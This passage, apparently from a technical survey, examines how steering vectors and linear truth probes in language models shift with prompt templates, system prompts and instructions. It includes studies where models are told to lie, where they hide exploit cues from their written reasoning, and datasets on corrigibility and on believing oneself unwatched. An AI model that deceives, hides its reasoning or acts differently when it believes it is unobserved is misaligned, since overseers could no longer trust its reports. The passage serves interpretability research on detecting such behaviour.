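where $\mathrm{Cov}(g)$ is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. For directions in the final activations, the matching formula uses $\mathrm{Cov}(g)$ itself instead of its inverse. In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, most pairs among 27 concepts came out nearly perpendicular, with the exceptions mainly among related concepts such as pairs of languages.

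This result is weaker support than it looks if, as Golechha and colleagues argue, near-perpendicular directions are common in high dimensions anyway. Park and colleagues also say that a whole family of inner products satisfies their condition and that they have no principle for choosing among them. They do not address the activations of intermediate layers, which most template studies record. Their argument is a good reason not to treat the ordinary cosine as a fact about meaning, but it does not give those studies another measure to use instead.

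How serious the problem is depends on where in the model the vectors come from. An attention head compares queries with keys by a dot product, and there too one can stretch one side and shrink the other without changing any output. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles among keys or among queries are not properties of the function the model computes. This particular change does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to doubt cosines measured there.

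Comparing directions from different layers is riskier. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors for different cues in the prompt, each taken from its own layer. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 although they come from layers between 12 and 41, and the paper describes them as aligned. The comparison has some meaning because every layer adds to the same residual stream. But the model may represent the same thing in different directions at different layers, so a low cosine could come from the difference in layer rather than in cue. The paper also rebuilds the vectors at one common layer, which removes this ambiguity. Even for vectors from the same layer, "aligned" would be a strong word for a cosine of 0.49, because $r$ is then about 1 by the formula above, meaning that as much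 of each vector is specific to its cue as is shared.

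## How much do steering vectors change with the prompt format and the system prompt?

Much of the evidence on steering vectors comes from Braun's comparison of seven prompt formats. It uses 36 datasets of two-answer questions that a language model wrote for an earlier project. Each dataset has 1,000 questions about one behaviour or attitude, such as preferring $10 now to $100 in a week. From each dataset, Braun set aside 500 questions for testing, put another 250 into all seven formats and extracted one vector per format, for a total of 252 vectors. Because the questions are the same in every format, differences between the vectors for one behaviour come from the format.

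### One dataset in two formats

The dataset "corrigible-neutral-HHH" tests whether a model would let people replace its goals with others that are neither better nor worse. In the question that *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses as its worked example, somebody proposes a new core goal that is as helpful and as dangerous as the old one. Option A accepts the change and option B refuses it. Two of the seven formats treat the question as follows.

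| | Appended answer | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the question | None | Positive: answer as someone who is "neutral and corrigible". Negative: an instruction that discourages this |
| Question and options | Identical in both versions | Identical in both versions |
| End of the prompt | Positive: "Answer: (A". Negative: "Answer: (B" | Stops before the letter in both versions |
| Readout position | The letter | The last token of the prompt |
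| Source of the contrast | The letter | The wording of the instruction |

The 54-word encouraging instruction goes beyond what the dataset tests, since it also tells the model to accept changes that are beneficial or match human wishes. A vector from the instruction format may therefore partly represent a general willingness to change.

In formats with five worked examples, the example answers show the behaviour in the positive prompts and its opposite in the negative ones. Four of the seven formats have an appended answer.

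### How far apart the vectors are

Seven formats make 21 pairs, and Braun reports ranges of cosine similarity for several groups of them.

| Formats compared | Number of pairs | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Appended answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 3 | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| All four formats with an appended answer | 6 | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| All three formats without an appended answer | 3 | 0.32 to 0.44 |
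| All seven formats | 21 | 0.07 to 0.86 |

Sampling noise cannot explain most of these gaps. Two vectors from separate sets of 250 pairs in the same format would usually have a cosine similarity well above 0.9, according to the estimates in the previous section.

The lowest value, 0.07, must come from a pair in which only one format has an appended answer, because the lowest values within the two groups are 0.25 and 0.32. Two unrelated vectors could easily reach 0.07 when activations vary unevenly, so it is hard to tell whether the vectors in this pair share anything.

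The three formats without an appended answer all have their readout just before the model answers, yet no two of their vectors have a cosine above 0.44, so the change in readout position that comes with an appended answer cannot be the only reason for low cosines. One of these formats has only an instruction, and another has an instruction followed by five examples that encourage the same behaviour. Adding the examples turned the vector by at least 64 degrees.

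When the prompts also end in an answer, the same addition matters less, and the cosine is at least 0.61. This is plausibly because the appended letter adds the same contrast to both vectors at the readout position. By the formula $\cos = 1/(1+r)$, a cosine of 0.61 means that the squared length of the format-specific component is about 0.6 times that of the shared component. For the formats without an answer, it is between 1.3 and 2.1 times.

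### How well the vectors steer

Braun tested every vector on the plain question and its options, with a prompt that stops just before the answer letter. The effect $\Delta m(x)$ on question $x$ is again the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer.

Vectors from all seven formats increased the gap on average, but 29% to 43% of test questions moved in the wrong direction, depending on the format. The effect depended far more on the behaviour than on the format. In the six datasets where steering worked best, the mean effect ranged from 2.12 to 3.15 logits, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 8 to 23, and at most 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. In the six where it worked worst, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and the mean effect was negative for some formats.

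Braun also ranked the formats on each dataset by their mean effect, and no format consistently came first. The instructions and examples were meant to evoke the behaviour more strongly than a bare letter does, but they didn't make steering more reliable.

If a behaviour was easy to steer with a vector from one format, it was usually easy to steer with vectors from the others. Many of the correlations between the effects of different formats across datasets were above 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were mixed. The effects of vectors from the format with only five examples correlated negatively with those of many other vectors, so they tended to work well on questions where those other vectors worked badly.

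### Why different vectors can have the same average effect

It may seem odd that two nearly perpendicular vectors steer a model equally well. A small amount of algebra shows that this is possible, even if they have nothing in common. For a small intervention, the change in the gap is approximately

$$\Delta m(x) \approx \lambda\, g_x \cdot d,$$

where $g_x$ is the gradient of the gap, meaning how fast the gap changes as the activation moves along each axis. Only the part of $d$ that lies along $g_x$ has an effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, many perpendicular vectors can have the same dot product with $g_x$.

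As an invented example in two dimensions, take $d_A = (1, 0)$, $d_B = (0, 1)$ and three questions, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Question | Gradient $g_x$ | Effect of $d_A$ | Effect of $d_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The cosine between the vectors is 0 and their mean effects are identical, but across the three questions their effects have a correlation of −1. If a second dataset has gradients half as long, both vectors have a mean effect of 1 on it, so their mean effects agree perfectly across datasets. This example exaggerates what Braun found.

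The example shows that a high correlation across datasets is weak evidence for a shared direction, although Braun's vectors may still share a component that produces most of the steering effect. A clearer reason for doubt comes from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well 40 behaviours could be steered in Llama-2-7B-Chat and in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat and found a rank correlation of 0.77. The two models have separate activation spaces, so the cosine between their vectors has no meaning. Some behaviours are easier to steer than others, whichever vector one uses.

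Braun similarly concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents a behaviour and much less on the template. Braun treats the seven vectors as different linear approximations of a nonlinear representation.

Part of the unreliability may come from the pair of labelled options that all seven formats share. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that the intended answer was A as often as B, but the vectors still steered better towards one letter than the other. The favoured letter was B for "corrigible-neutral-HHH" and A for a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model. In some datasets, the letter and whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No" together explained a large share of the variation between questions. If this bias comes from the options in the test question, switching from an appended answer to an instruction would not remove it.

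### Limits of the format comparison

Braun's experiment changes the format much more than the wording. The cosine of 0.07 shows how much a steering vector can change when the contrast comes from an instruction or from examples instead of a letter, and the readout position also changes. It doesn't estimate the effect of rewording an instruction, because the experiment never compares two paraphrases of the same instruction.

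All the test prompts in the steering experiments have the plain format, which is closest to the one with only an appended answer, and Braun acknowledges that this may favour vectors from that format. The choice of layer may also favour them. Braun used layer 13 because Tan and colleagues had found that it worked best, but they had chosen it with vectors from appended answers. Another layer might work better for vectors from instructions.

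Braun added each vector with $\lambda = 1$, so a format that gives a longer vector in a less effective direction could have the same mean effect as another format. The experiment also covers only one model, from 2023, and only multiple-choice questions. Braun expects the results to hold for other models and for other methods that add a constant vector, partly because of preliminary tests, but did not verify this systematically.

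### Instructions in the system prompt and the user's message

A deployed steering vector has to work on prompts unlike those it came from, because the system prompt depends on the product and users write what they like. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt that encourages or discourages the target behaviour. The five settings for the dataset "believes it is not being watched by humans" are as follows.

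| Setting | System prompt | Sentence before the question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A default prompt that asks for a helpful, honest and concise assistant | None |
| User, encouraging | Default | "You believe you are not being watched by humans." |
| User, discouraging | Default | "You believe you are being watched by humans." |
| System, encouraging | The encouraging sentence | None |
| System, discouraging | The discouraging sentence | None |

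They extracted a vector in one setting and applied it in another. In two of their four tests, they extracted the vector with the plain prompt and applied it when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they extracted it with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user's message discouraged it, or the other way round.

This design isolates the effect of the added text on the vector better than Braun's does. Within each setting, the positive and negative prompts contain the same added sentence and differ only in the appended answer. The activations are always read at the answer. Any change in the direction beyond sampling noise therefore comes from the interaction term $m_{y,T}$ in the derivation above.

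To measure steering, Tan and colleagues applied each vector at seven strengths from $\lambda = -1.5$ to $\lambda = 1.5$, computed the mean logit gap at each strength, and fitted a straight line. The slope of this line is the steerability $s$. They then compared a vector from setting A with one from setting B, both applied in setting B:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}.$$

Suppose that in setting B, the vector from B raises the gap by 2 logits per unit of $\lambda$ and the vector from setting A raises it by 1.5. The relative steerability is then 0.75. A value of 1 means that the vector from A works as well as the vector from B, and a negative value means that the vector from A steers in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues first scaled all vectors for a behaviour to the same length, so differences in length cannot explain the ratio.

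Relative steerability can be high even when steering barely works in the new setting, because the local vector may be equally weak. The ratio is also unstable when its denominator, local steerability, is small, so cases below 0.25 were left out.

Across behaviours, steerability on prompts like those used for extraction had a rank correlation with steerability on changed prompts of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors that worked well on their own prompts mostly still worked on changed prompts, but steering was weaker on average, particularly in Qwen. The correlations do not measure this drop, since they would be the same if every vector lost half of its effect.

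### Transfer and the model's unsteered behaviour

To understand why some vectors transfer better than others, Tan and colleagues looked at how differently the model behaves in the two settings without steering. For example, if an added sentence lowers the mean logit gap from 1 to −3, the difference is 4. They expected vectors to transfer worse when this difference is larger, and compared the difference with both the relative steerability and the cosine between the two vectors.

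| Rank correlation of the difference in unsteered behaviour with | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Relative steerability | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Cosine between the vectors | −0.63 | −0.86 |

The correlation between the difference in behaviour and transfer has the expected sign, but Tan and colleagues rightly call it weak. Squaring the correlations shows that the difference in behaviour accounts for about 7% of the variation in transfer ranks in Llama and 21% in Qwen. It accounts for more of the variation in cosine ranks, about 40% in Llama and 74% in Qwen. How much an instruction changes the model's behaviour is therefore a fairly good predictor of how much the direction changes, but a much weaker predictor of how well the old vector steers in the new setting.

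This fits Braun's results, where large differences in direction also had little effect on average steering. It is stronger evidence that the direction really depends on the prompt, because the readout position and the source of the contrast stay the same. However, the rank correlation of −0.86 does not measure how much the cosines change, and it would be the same if they ran from 0.99 down to 0.95 or from 0.9 down to 0.1.

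One possible explanation is that the vector partly represents obedience. When the added sentence encourages the behaviour, the positive answer follows the instruction and the negative answer violates it. When the sentence discourages the behaviour, the roles are reversed. Let $s$ now stand for the part of the vector that is the same in every setting, and $o$ for the difference between an answer that follows the instruction and one that violates it, and suppose that the two are perpendicular. Then

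$$d_{\text{enc}} = s + o, \qquad d_{\text{disc}} = s - o, \qquad \cos(d_{\text{enc}}, d_{\text{disc}}) = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2 - \lVert o\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert o\rVert^2}.$$

If $o$ is half as long as $s$, the cosine between $d_{\text{enc}}$ and $d_{\text{disc}}$ is 0.6, while each has a cosine of 0.89 with the vector from the plain prompt. A sentence that the model follows more readily would presumably make $o$ longer and also change the unsteered behaviour more, which would produce a negative correlation like the ones in the table. This explanation is speculative but easy to test. If it is right, an unrelated instruction about which answer to give should yield a direction similar to $d_{\text{enc}} - d_{\text{disc}}$.

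Even a weak link between transfer and unsteered behaviour is inconvenient, because people usually steer a model towards something it does not already do. Tan and colleagues point out that vectors tend to transfer less well in these cases.

Their experiment supports only limited conclusions about system prompts. None of the four tests changes the system prompt alone. Two keep it the same, and the other two also change the user's message. All the added sentences also concern the target behaviour directly, whereas a typical system prompt is much longer and mostly covers other things, such as the assistant's tone or the tools it may use. Such a prompt might leave the vector almost unchanged, but these tests don't show whether it would. The materials also have a small flaw. In the dataset on the belief that AI is not an existential threat, the sentence meant to encourage the belief says that AI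 very likely is one, so it appears to have been swapped with the discouraging sentence.

Both models are also several generations old. Tan and colleagues tested two others, Gemma-2-2B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and found that largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in all four models. But that comparison used matching prompts for extraction and testing, so it doesn't show what happens when the system prompt changes.

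### Vectors from different cues in newer models

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* uses newer models (Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B) and changes a different part of the prompt. Each multiple-choice question comes with a cue that points to a wrong answer. The cue is a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of XML metadata, a hint about how to exploit the grader, or an insider tip that would be unethical to use. Models often pick the suggested answer without mentioning the cue in their written reasoning, and the vectors are meant to make them mention it.

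For each cue, the vector is the difference between the mean activations of responses that mention the cue and those that do not. Another language model sorts the responses into these groups. If there were a single direction for mentioning cues, the four vectors should be similar. The cosines between them in Gemma-3 12B, on questions from GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), are as follows.

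| | XML (layer 12) | Grader (layer 7) | Unethical tip (layer 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (layer 15) | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.82 |
| XML (layer 12) | | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| Grader (layer 7) | | | −0.13 |

Three of the four vectors clearly point in related directions, but the vector for the grader cue does not. In the smaller models, the vectors show no consistent alignment. In Gemma-3 4B, for example, the cosine is 0.05 between the XML and grader vectors and −0.84 between the grader and unethical-tip vectors.

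The low cosines may partly reflect the difference in layer. In Gemma-3 12B, the grader vector differs most from the others, but it also comes from the earliest layer. In a similar comparison between sets of questions, the vectors that failed to align also came from very early layers. High cosines are somewhat more informative, because a difference in layer would normally reduce the similarity. Such a difference can't easily explain the cosine of 0.82 between layers 15 and 41, although a few very high-variance directions that persist through the layers could also raise it.

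The choice of layer also adds noise. For each cue, the paper uses the layer at which a linear probe best predicted whether a response would mention the cue. On GPQA, even the best probes reached AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.70, and these scores are inflated because the layer was chosen for its score on the test data. With probes this weak, another sample of questions could easily have led to a different layer and therefore a different vector.

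Differences in layer cannot explain every low cosine, because the XML and grader vectors in Gemma-3 4B are almost perpendicular even though they come from neighbouring layers, 32 and 33. Sampling noise is a serious alternative explanation. If a probe can hardly tell the two groups of responses apart, their average activations probably differ little relative to the variation within each group. A typical GPQA vector is also computed from only about 277 training responses. Measuring the cosine between vectors computed from separate halves of the same training data would show whether each vector is stable enough to compare.

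The −0.84 cosine also suggests that random vectors are a misleading baseline. The paper compares its cosines with those of random vectors, which would mostly fall within about 0.02 of zero, so −0.84 looks like an enormous effect. But it is implausible that mentioning a hint about the grader is nearly the opposite of mentioning an unethical tip, and the paper offers no interpretation. More likely, both vectors lie mostly along the same high-variance direction, with opposite signs for reasons unrelated to the cues.

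The vectors that the paper rebuilds at one common layer have much higher average cosines, at 0.88 in both Gemma-3 4B and Gemma-3 12B and 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B. The common layer may not explain the whole increase, because the rebuilt vectors also come from different data, which consists of ready-made responses that either mention the cue or ignore it. If these responses use similar phrases for all four cues, those phrases become part of every vector and raise the cosines.

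A comparison for the Stanford cue suggests that the source of the responses matters. At the same layer, the vector from ready-made responses and the one from the model's own responses have a cosine of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. The two vectors in Qwen are nearly orthogonal, so at least for that cue, high agreement among vectors of one kind is no reason to discount low agreement among vectors of the other kind. A clean test would extract vectors from the model's own responses to all four cues at one layer.

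As in Braun's experiment, vectors that pointed in different directions didn't have clearly different steering effects. The paper also found vectors by optimisation, adjusting each one until the steered model was likely to give a response that took the cue into account. In the comparison for the Stanford cue, these vectors had cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value with the differences of means. Even so, vectors from all four methods raised the share of responses that mention the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points in Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

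The results for transfer between cues are less convincing. How much a vector helped depended mainly on the cue in the test prompt and hardly at all on the cue used to extract it. But steering had little effect on GPQA, where the paper varied the cues. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors tested on their own cue raised the share of responses that mention it by 18 points for the unethical tip, 6 for the professor, 4 for the metadata and 1 for the grader. The 90% margin of error for the professor cue is about 9 points. Vectors can look interchangeable simply because their effects are this small. The four cues differ in content as well as wording, so the comparison doesn't show how much rephrasing the professor's opinion would change a vector's direction.

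## Does a truth direction depend on how the model is asked?

A truth probe would be most useful on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, where no one can check whether it still works. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Exactly one of the two versions is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The method trains a linear probe to minimise

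$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

where $x^+$ is the version with "Yes" and $x^-$ the version with "No". The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for both.

Burns and colleagues used several templates for each dataset. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that the template can change what such a method finds. They first proved that any yes-no feature of the question satisfies the condition as well as truth does. For example, a probe that gives $p(x^+) = 1$ and $p(x^-) = 0$ for questions that mention cats, and the reverse for all others, brings both terms to zero. Which probe training finds then depends on which feature stands out most in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random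 to the end of film reviews, unsupervised methods mostly detected the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance.

Their template test is less artificial. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and three templates:

- a default with the question, an answer and "True or false?"
- a "literal" version that first tells the reader to take each question literally and avoid common myths
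- a "professor" version that presents the same text as instructions given to a Professor Smith.

Each method was run with 50 random seeds on activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Both longer templates gave higher accuracy than the default, especially for two simpler methods, one that clusters the activations and one that takes their first principal component. The differences were less systematic in two 11-billion-parameter models, and accuracy for one of them mostly stayed at chance.

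Farquhar and colleagues call these details of the prompt irrelevant to what the model knows, which is debatable because a warning about myths is relevant to a dataset of myths. Their claim that nobody has a principled way to choose among the three templates is more convincing. A later paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), introduces a method that removes distracting features such as the random words, but the method's scores still vary with the template.

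### Nine tasks and five templates

Labels determine which feature a probe finds, so researchers can test whether that feature lies in the same direction in every template. Poulis and colleagues did this with a probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. They extended the statements about cities to nine tasks.

| Task | What judging the statement requires | Example |
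|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece |
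| A1, A2, A3 | One, two or three arithmetic operations | 37 + 15 = 52 |

One template is the bare statement, the usual choice in earlier work on truth directions. The other four put a question before the statement and "Answer:" after it:

- "Is the following correct?"
- "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?"
- "Are you able to evaluate the following statement…?"
- the same question about an arithmetic expression.

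The layer affects what a probe detects, even within one template. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F0 probe is almost perfect on its own task from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on the negated statements in F1 is about 0, so it ranks nearly every false statement above every true one. A probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together would do the same, since "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true although the two don't match. The reversal disappears in the middle layers. A low cosine between templates in the early layers may therefore reflect this match rather than truth. For arithmetic and for counting over more than two cities, truth becomes readable only in later layers.

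### Bare statements and questions

For F0 to F2, the probe directions from bare statements and from "Is the following correct?" are almost perpendicular. For the other tasks, the cosine similarity between the two directions is also low in the early and middle layers but rises in the last layers.

By contrast, probes from the four templates with questions align closely with each other. This is the most direct evidence so far on paraphrase, because these templates change only the question and keep the same answer cue and order of parts. The probes align even when the questions ask for different answer words. One question asks for "TRUE or FALSE", while another, "Are you able to evaluate…?", invites a yes or no, and its literal answer is the same for true and false statements. So the shared direction is unlikely to represent one particular answer word, although it could represent a more general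 choice between accepting and rejecting the statement.

### How much of the change comes from "Answer:"?

The question template adds a question and a cue to the bare statement, and Poulis and colleagues ran controls to separate the effects of the two. Replacing the colon in "Answer:" with a full stop made little difference. Another control kept the question but dropped the cue. Two others kept the cue but replaced the question with a sentence with the same number of tokens, either "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright."

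The results fit into a table of cosines with the probe from bare statements.

| | Prompt ends with the statement | Prompt ends with "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 1 (the bare statement itself) | Low in most layers (with another opening sentence) |
| "Is the following correct?" | High | Lower still, and almost 0 for F0 to F2 |

Without the cue, the question hardly changes the direction. This is surprising, because the question comes first and the model can use it when processing every token of the statement. With the cue, the direction changes even when the prompt doesn't ask about truth, and a question changes it further. Poulis and colleagues present their result as an effect of instructions, but they acknowledge that the question alone isn't enough. The controls suggest that much of the change comes from recording activations after the statement, where the model is about to answer,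 rather than at the end of the statement. The table doesn't include a template with only a statement followed by "Answer:".

### Could the training of the probes explain the low cosines?

In the main model, each F0 probe has 4,096 weights but only 1,116 training examples, so the data don't fully determine the probe. A low cosine similarity between probes trained on different templates therefore may not be due to the templates. Poulis and colleagues could have checked this by comparing probes trained on separate halves of the data from one template, but they don't report that comparison.

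Their other comparisons partly make up for this. Probes from differently worded questions have a high cosine with each other, and so do probes from the bare statement and from the question without a cue. These comparisons used the same number of examples and the same training method, and the probes would not align if training produced nearly arbitrary weights. The low cosine between probes from bare statements and from questions with a cue therefore very probably reflects a real difference.

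Exactly how far the direction turns between templates is less certain. Training the probes on the same statements can raise the cosine similarity between directions from similar templates, while noisier activations after "Answer:" would lower it. All the directions also come from logistic probes. Nobody has published the cosine similarity between difference-of-means directions for these templates, so it isn't clear whether a steering vector computed that way would turn as much.

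### Transfer does not follow the cosine

Poulis and colleagues also applied the probes trained on bare statements to activations from the prompt "Is the following correct?" and compared the AUROC with that on bare statements. If the cosine predicted how well the probes transfer, they would do worst on the simple facts.

| Tasks | Cosine between the two probes | Loss when the bare-statement probe moves to the question template |
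|---|---|---|
| F0, F1 | Almost 0 | Sharp, but only at particular layers |
| F2 | Almost 0 | None singled out |
| F3, F4, F5 | Low, then higher in the last layers | Large throughout |
| A1, A2, A3 | Low, then higher in the last layers | Moderate; largest for A1 at layer 12 |

Probes for the counting tasks transfer worse than those for the simple facts, even though the counting tasks have higher cosine similarities in the last layers. The loss for A1 at layer 12 means little, because the probe's AUROC there is only about 0.65 even on bare statements.

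Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a likely explanation. They trained probes on different kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each probe on the others. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in transfer. A cosine weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

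Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they study have fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Differences between probes along the remaining dimensions lower their ordinary cosine similarity but hardly change their scores.

In an invented example, $w_A = (1, 3, 0)$ and $w_B = (1, 0, 3)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.1. If the test activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along each of the other two, with no correlation between axes, the numerator of the weighted cosine is 100. Both square roots in the denominator are $\sqrt{100 + 9}$, so the weighted cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92.

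The 98% is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If $w_B$ separates true from false almost perfectly on that data, as nearly all these probes do on their own data, a probe with highly correlated scores must do so too. The weighted cosine is still the better measure of whether two probes would classify statements the same way, but its value depends on the test prompts as well as the probes.

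Poulis and colleagues report only the ordinary cosine. Their variance figures suggest that weighting would change the results most for simple facts. At layer 25, the probe direction accounts for 17% of the activation variance for F0 but only about 1% for F4 and F5. When true and false statements are as far apart as they are in F0, even a probe with a small overlap can rank them correctly.

### When a question helps

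Adding a question to the prompt can also help probes generalise. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one-step sums without a question has a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the factual tasks F0 to F2. This rises to 1.0 when the template includes a general question about correctness or truth. Probes trained on two-step sums generalise weakly without a question but reach 0.96 with one. Probes trained on three-step sums also improve, except with "Is the following correct?", where their AUROC is only 0.59 even on their own task.

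The two control sentences do not have this effect, although the same cue follows them. So the cue may account for much of the change in direction, but the improvement requires a request to judge the statement. A plausible reason is that such a request makes the model give the same kind of verdict for sums and for cities. The wording of the request matters somewhat, since the question about arithmetic expressions helps less than the general questions.

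Despite the improvement, generalisation to counting tasks stays poor in every template. A probe trained on counting over two cities has an AUROC of 0.57 on counting over five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helps probes trained on counting tasks to classify simple facts, whereas in the Llama models it helps those trained on arithmetic. In some tasks, most clearly F3, questions also make truth readable only at a later layer.

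### Instructions to lie

If researchers record a model's activations just before it gives a verdict, the probe might detect the verdict rather than whether the statement is true. The two almost always agree when the model answers honestly. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, separated verdict from truth by telling the model to lie.

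Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given three instructions: a neutral one, one that asks for honesty, and one that tells a "dishonest AI assistant" to judge the statement incorrectly. It judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under both the neutral and the honest instruction, and 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes at the last token before the answer could predict whether the model would say "True" or "False" under all three instructions.

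Long and colleagues conclude that the model preserves the facts and only switches its answer in later layers, but their probes don't show this. They trained a separate probe for each instruction, using the answer the model was told to give as the label. When the model lies consistently, this label is the reverse of the truth, so a probe can predict it whether the activations represent the truth or the instructed answer.

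The cosine between the honest and deceptive probes would help show whether the activations represent only the truth of the statement or the answer the model is about to give. In the first case, the deceptive probe has to reverse the honest probe's weights, so the cosine should be near −1. In the second, both probes can use the same weights, so it should be near 1. Long and colleagues don't report this cosine.

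They did measure how much the instruction changes the activations overall, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into features drawn from a large set, with only a few active at once. The average features under the honest and neutral instructions had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Between the honest and deceptive instructions, the similarity fell sharply from layer 10 to layer 16. But these averages combine true and false statements, so they mostly capture the shift that is the same for both, which cancels in a difference of means. The fall shows that the model processes an instruction to lie differently, but it doesn't show that the truth direction rotates.

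Ying and colleagues put true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". True statements violate this request, so the researchers labelled them lies and labelled the false statements honest. If the instruction did not change the truth direction, a probe trained on ordinary facts would rank the statements in the usual order, and its AUROC on these reversed labels would be near 0. If the probe detected whether the model does what the user expects, the AUROC would be near 1. It was about 0.55, close to chance, so the probe apparently lost most of its ability to separate true statements from false ones.

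A probe trained on the dishonest prompt had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary facts. A value of 0 would mean that the probe had found the ordinary truth direction with its sign reversed, so 0.28 suggests a partial overlap. Together these values, from a model with 70 billion parameters, are the clearest sign that an instruction can change how truth appears in the activations. However, the instruction was extreme, and Ying and colleagues averaged the activations over the statement's tokens instead of recording them at an answer cue.

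### Text that should not matter

Some context should change a truth probe's output. For example, "The children are wet" becomes more plausible after "Four children are playing in some water". In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond to such premises and ignore irrelevant ones. They compared probe outputs for a hypothesis alone and after a relevant premise, an unrelated premise, or a premise with its letters replaced by random characters.

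In Llama-2-7B, on school science questions, a logistic probe gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 after premises that support them, and 0.24 after premises that contradict them. This is a good result for a probe trained without premises. But unrelated premises moved its output 0.90 times as much as relevant ones, and random characters moved it 1.04 times as much.

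Training the probe on prompts with premises reduced these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52, mostly because the probe responded more strongly to relevant premises, whose averages moved to 0.92 and 0.10. An unrelated premise moved the probability by roughly 0.25 before this training and 0.24 after, estimated by multiplying the ratios by the size of the response. So a template with premises makes the probe more sensitive to relevant text but hardly less sensitive to unrelated text.

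Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of premises along these directions in Llama-2-13B. Shifting a premise towards "false" lowered the probability of hypotheses that follow from it by up to about ten percentage points. The probe's direction therefore has some causal effect on how the model uses the premise, even though it is sensitive to irrelevant text.

The wording of the statement can also affect how well probes separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, putting their clauses in an unusual order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. On the original statements of the simplest dataset, probes in Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as the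 model assigned lower probability to the changed text, with a slope of −0.43 for linear probes. On MMLU, the slope for nonlinear probes was −1.76.

These slopes are hard to translate into a loss of accuracy. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a slope standardised on both axes cannot go below −1 with only one predictor. The downward trend appeared across all datasets and model families.

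Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the changed statements. If the direction had only rotated, the new probe would have found it and the AUROC would have stayed the same. The fall therefore means that true and false statements move closer together relative to their scatter. The same fall appears when the model rates statements as true or false after six examples, where the slope is −0.64. Part of the reason may be that a model that cannot recognise a misspelt city has no fact to represent. But the separation also weakened on questions the model had answered correctly in the original benchmark.

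### The case for a shared direction

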